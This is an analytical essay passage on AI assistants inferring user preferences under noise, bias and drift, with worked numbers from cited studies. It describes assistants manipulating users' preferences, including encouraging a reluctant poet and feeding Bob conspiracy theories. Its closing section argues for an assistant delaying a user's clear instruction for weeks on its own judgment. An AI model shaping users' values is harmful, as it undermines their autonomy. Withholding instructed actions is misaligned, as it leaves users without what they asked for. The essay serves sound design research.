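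An assistant that serves someone's original wishes can also change the person and then ignore what they now want. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one would not make him happy. The assistant encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then dislikes the life, valuing it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

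A less dramatic problem is that the more often the user corrects this kind of assistant, the less weight it gives each correction. If it assumes that θ is fixed, it can explain a run of contrary choices only by concluding that the user chooses carelessly, which means a low β. Suppose it considers the old preference 20 times as likely as the new one, and under either the preferred food is worth 1 more than the other. Each correction multiplies the odds of the new preference by e^β. With β at 2, the new preference becomes the more likely one after two corrections. If earlier contrary choices have led the assistant to lower β to 0.5, that takes six.

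*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this concern from single users to whole populations, whose values also change between generations or when circumstances suddenly change. It argues that systems closely fitted to people's past preferences will become less and less aligned with what people want.

The two policies fail in opposite ways, and we can't tell from the mathematics alone which failure is worse. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. Bob might hate exercise at first and love it after the assistant persuades him to start. Most people would then want the assistant to do exactly what seemed objectionable before. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a later paper on the same model, concludes that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, and that designers should try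 to govern it instead of aiming for neutrality. This seems right for an assistant meant to teach or to help with bad habits, but someone has to decide which influences are acceptable.

The influence is easier to measure than to judge. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's preferences develop with the assistant and how they would have developed if it had done nothing. A company could estimate this by giving a feature to a random half of its users and comparing the two groups' preferences months later. That would show whether the feature changes preferences on average, but not whether it changed Alice's.

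### Simulations with the wrong model of the person

Researchers have also measured what happens when an observer is wrong about how people turn preferences into choices. Most of these studies concern biases and careless errors, and the earliest looked at observers that mistake a bias for a preference.

Evans and colleagues gave their model a single trip in which someone heads for the vegetarian cafe but ends up in the donut shop. The two main explanations it produced were that the person's choices are very noisy, or that the person gives in to temptation without foreseeing it. On the second explanation, the person must value the cafe more than the donuts, or they would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. The model's conclusion about the person's preference therefore depended on the noise level assumed beforehand. In the three-episode example, the probability that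 the person prefers the cafe rose from 0.59 when the researchers lowered the prior probability of high noise.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested a wider range of biases on simulated people, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. An observer watched each person and calculated how probable each possible reward function was. If the observer wrongly assumed the person was a Boltzmann chooser, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to take account of a larger one farther away. The observer becomes wrongly confident that the distant reward can't be much larger.

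However, when the observer had the right model of the bias, it often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues give an example from driving, with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars almost regardless of what they valued, so the observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of 25%, the same as a blind guess. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake while the others merged, and the typical probability rose to 50%.

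In many of the simulations, an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that used the Boltzmann assumption. This suggests that an assistant would benefit from knowing that a user is tempted by fast delivery, even if it didn't know how strongly. But the researchers chose each person's bias themselves, whereas an assistant has to infer it from behaviour that a change in taste could also explain.

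#### How much a small error matters

Every model of a person is at least slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a slightly wrong model can lead to a badly wrong estimate of θ. When a person chooses from a continuous range of actions, then for any set of observed choices there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model, but for whom the squared error in the estimate of θ is more than half of the largest possible.

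The proof works by giving this person a peculiar attraction to exactly the actions that the observer happened to see. Because these actions are a tiny part of the range, the person's behaviour overall hardly differs from the model. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely and look for a condition that excludes them. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more valuable never makes the person less inclined to choose it. The precise version, called strong log-concavity, has a constant c that measures how sharply the probabilities of choice respond to θ. Under this condition,

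expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's. Halving D halves the limit on the error.

A better model of the person gives a tighter guarantee, but the guarantee can still be very weak. Hong and colleagues also bound D for someone who is more short-sighted than the model assumes. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.8 that the observer assumes is 0.9, their formula allows D to be as high as 20. A model with an error that large could give the person's actual choices a probability of about one in 500 million. Even an accurate θ doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a new environment can magnify a small error in it.

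Their experiments were more encouraging. In simple grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, errors in the estimated reward generally grew gradually as the model of the person became less accurate. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the observer's model from near-perfect play towards the way these people played, the observer's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily.

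These results are compatible with the failures that Chan, Critch and Dragan found, because treating a strongly biased person as a Boltzmann chooser can be a large error. They apply less well to preference drift, because the theorem assumes that a single true θ generated all the data and that the data identify it. If the user's taste changed in June, the estimate may lie between the old taste and the new one, and an accurate model of the user's biases will not correct it.

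#### Fitting β

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied a simpler improvement, measuring β instead of setting it to 1. They gave people tasks with known goals, found the β that best explained the people's choices, and used it to infer unknown goals. In simulations, this worked nearly as well as knowing the true β. It also reduced losses when the simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic.

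Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a choice is worse than the best option by g, its probability under the person's true preferences is at most e^(−βg). When g is 2, this limit is 14% for a β of 1 but less than 0.005% for a β of 5. An observer who sets β too high therefore treats one slip as nearly conclusive evidence against the person's true preferences. If the person never slips, the true preferences remain among the best explanations whatever β the observer assumes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise anyone unsure of β to guess low.

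Their advice suits people whose preferences are fixed. An observer that assumes a low β infers less from any one choice, so it is less likely to mistake noise for a changed preference but more likely to miss a real change. In the ratings example, the second mistake was much worse once tastes were drifting at 0.5. An assistant that assumes a low β should therefore also give old choices less weight, so that its caution about new ones does not keep it acting on a preference the user no longer has.

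The calibration tasks could help with this problem, though the study did not test this use. An assistant could measure β with known goals before and after June to check whether the user had become more careless. It could then attribute the rest of the change in behaviour to θ or to a bias. The test would depend on people being as careful in a calibration task as they are when ordering dinner. It might also be tedious, since each of the seven people in the study's experiment gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals.

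More recently, Horter and colleagues tested their proposal to lower β for comparisons that a bias may have affected, using a language model to judge how likely a bias was. In their main test, the training data favoured a biased answer over the correct one three times out of four. The model gave the correct answer 42% of the time before this training, about 2% after training with a fixed β, and 68% after training with the adjusted β. The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time.

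These reasoning problems had correct answers, so the researchers could check which choices were mistakes. No such check exists for a user who begins ordering Italian food. A judge that mistook the new taste for a bias would lower β for the orders that reveal that taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model reinterpret what people say they prefer risks paternalism.

None of these studies lets θ and β vary together over time. Evans and colleagues infer preferences, noise and bias jointly, but treat all three as constant. Chan, Critch and Dragan give each simulated person a fixed reward function, as do Hong and colleagues. Ghosal and colleagues let β differ between kinds of feedback, and Horter and colleagues let it differ between comparisons, but both keep preferences fixed. Cha lets preferences change but keeps noise constant within each simulation. The results therefore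 show how much harm a wrong model of noise or a wrong model of drift does, but not how often an assistant would mistake a change in noise for a change in preferences, or the reverse, when both are changing.

### Keeping both explanations

An assistant that cannot tell which explanation is right can choose actions that do reasonably well under both. In the ratings example, giving each new rating a weight of one quarter would produce a squared error of 0.14 if the taste is fixed and 0.79 if it drifts at 0.5. Both errors are larger than the right model's, but neither is disastrous. If there is a 25% chance that the taste is drifting, this weight has an average error of about 0.30 after 30 ratings, compared with 0.38 for a weight of one half and 1.2 for averaging all the ratings.

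The assistant would do better to run both models and shift its trust towards the one that predicts better. Suppose it starts with even odds between a fixed taste and a drift of 0.5, and knows that the noise variance is 1. The odds will typically reach 20 to 1 in favour of the correct model after about 12 ratings if the taste is drifting, or about 25 if it is fixed. The earlier test needed 216 ratings because it had to estimate both variances from scratch, whereas here the assistant only chooses between two given values. But if neither model is right, for instance because the user's moods last several weeks, the assistant can just as quickly become confident in one of them anyway.

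This kind of hedging works only because the assistant considers a few plausible explanations. If it had to allow for every possible reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann's result would apply, and no policy could guarantee regret below half the maximum.

A more cautious assistant could require every explanation to agree. Carroll and colleagues propose a version of this for people whose preferences the assistant can influence. A policy π is acceptable only if

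EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as θ judges it. Among the acceptable policies, the assistant picks one that it could not improve for one θ without making things worse for another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. But Bob's natural self objects to every conspiracy theory, so in his case the only acceptable policy is to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* takes this as evidence that such caution makes alignment trivial unless designers add some way of evaluating preference changes. An assistant can reduce the problem by ignoring far-fetched values of θ, but it then has to decide which ones are far-fetched.

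### Asking

Asking a question can resolve the uncertainty faster than waiting for more choices, and the best kind of question depends on β. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people choose very noisily, an observer learns more by asking them to compare two options than by asking them to demonstrate what they want, because a demonstration gives them many more ways to go wrong. When people choose reliably, demonstrations are more informative. In the experiment with seven people, the controls made demonstrations difficult, and an observer that used the fitted β to decide what to ask learned considerably more than one that assumed a β of 1.

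Ghosal and colleagues left out the time and effort it takes a person to answer questions. An assistant that asks every Friday whether the user still likes Thai food would soon be more annoying than one that occasionally orders the wrong dinner. Asking is most useful when the two explanations lead to different actions and taking the wrong one would be a serious mistake.

Questions are less useful when the assistant may have caused the change. Once Bob has become a believer, he will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories, and Alice will sincerely ask for fast food. The assistant would learn what they want now, but not whether it should have helped cause it. It could instead ask earlier, when Alice first tells it to refuse unhealthy food, what should happen if she changes her mind and whether she would like a day to reconsider. Her original wishes would then have clear but limited authority,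 though she would have to predict a change that she may not be able to imagine.

### Delaying what cannot be undone

Ordering the wrong dinner usually does little harm, so an assistant can experiment with dinners. It should be more careful with steps the user can't reverse. Suppose a user who has begun ordering Italian asks the assistant to give up their place on a Thai cookery course with a long waiting list. The assistant estimates a 70% chance that the user's taste has really changed. Giving up the place by mistake would do the user 50 units of harm, and each week of delay does 2 units of harm if the change is real. If the change isn't real, the user has a 50% chance each week of realising it.

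Waiting one week then saves 0.3 × 0.5 × 50 = 7.5 on average and costs 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, so it is worthwhile. If the user still wants to leave after that week, the probability that the change is real rises to 82%. A second week then saves 4.4 on average and costs 1.6. A third is still just worthwhile, at 2.4 against 1.8. A fourth would save 1.3 and cost 1.9, so the assistant should give up the place if the user still wants to leave after three weeks.

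The delay also does harm that these numbers don't include, because the user gave a clear instruction and the assistant did not carry it out. The assistant should at least tell the user that it is waiting and let them overrule it. Delay can also have irreversible effects, for example if the course stops giving refunds in the second week.

The assistant can often separate the part of a request that matters only today from the part that lasts. When Alice asks it to forget her old rule and order fast food, it could order the meal but keep the rule until she confirms the next day that she wants to drop it. The downside is one unhealthy meal if she had given in to temptation, or one unnecessary question if her preferences had really changed.
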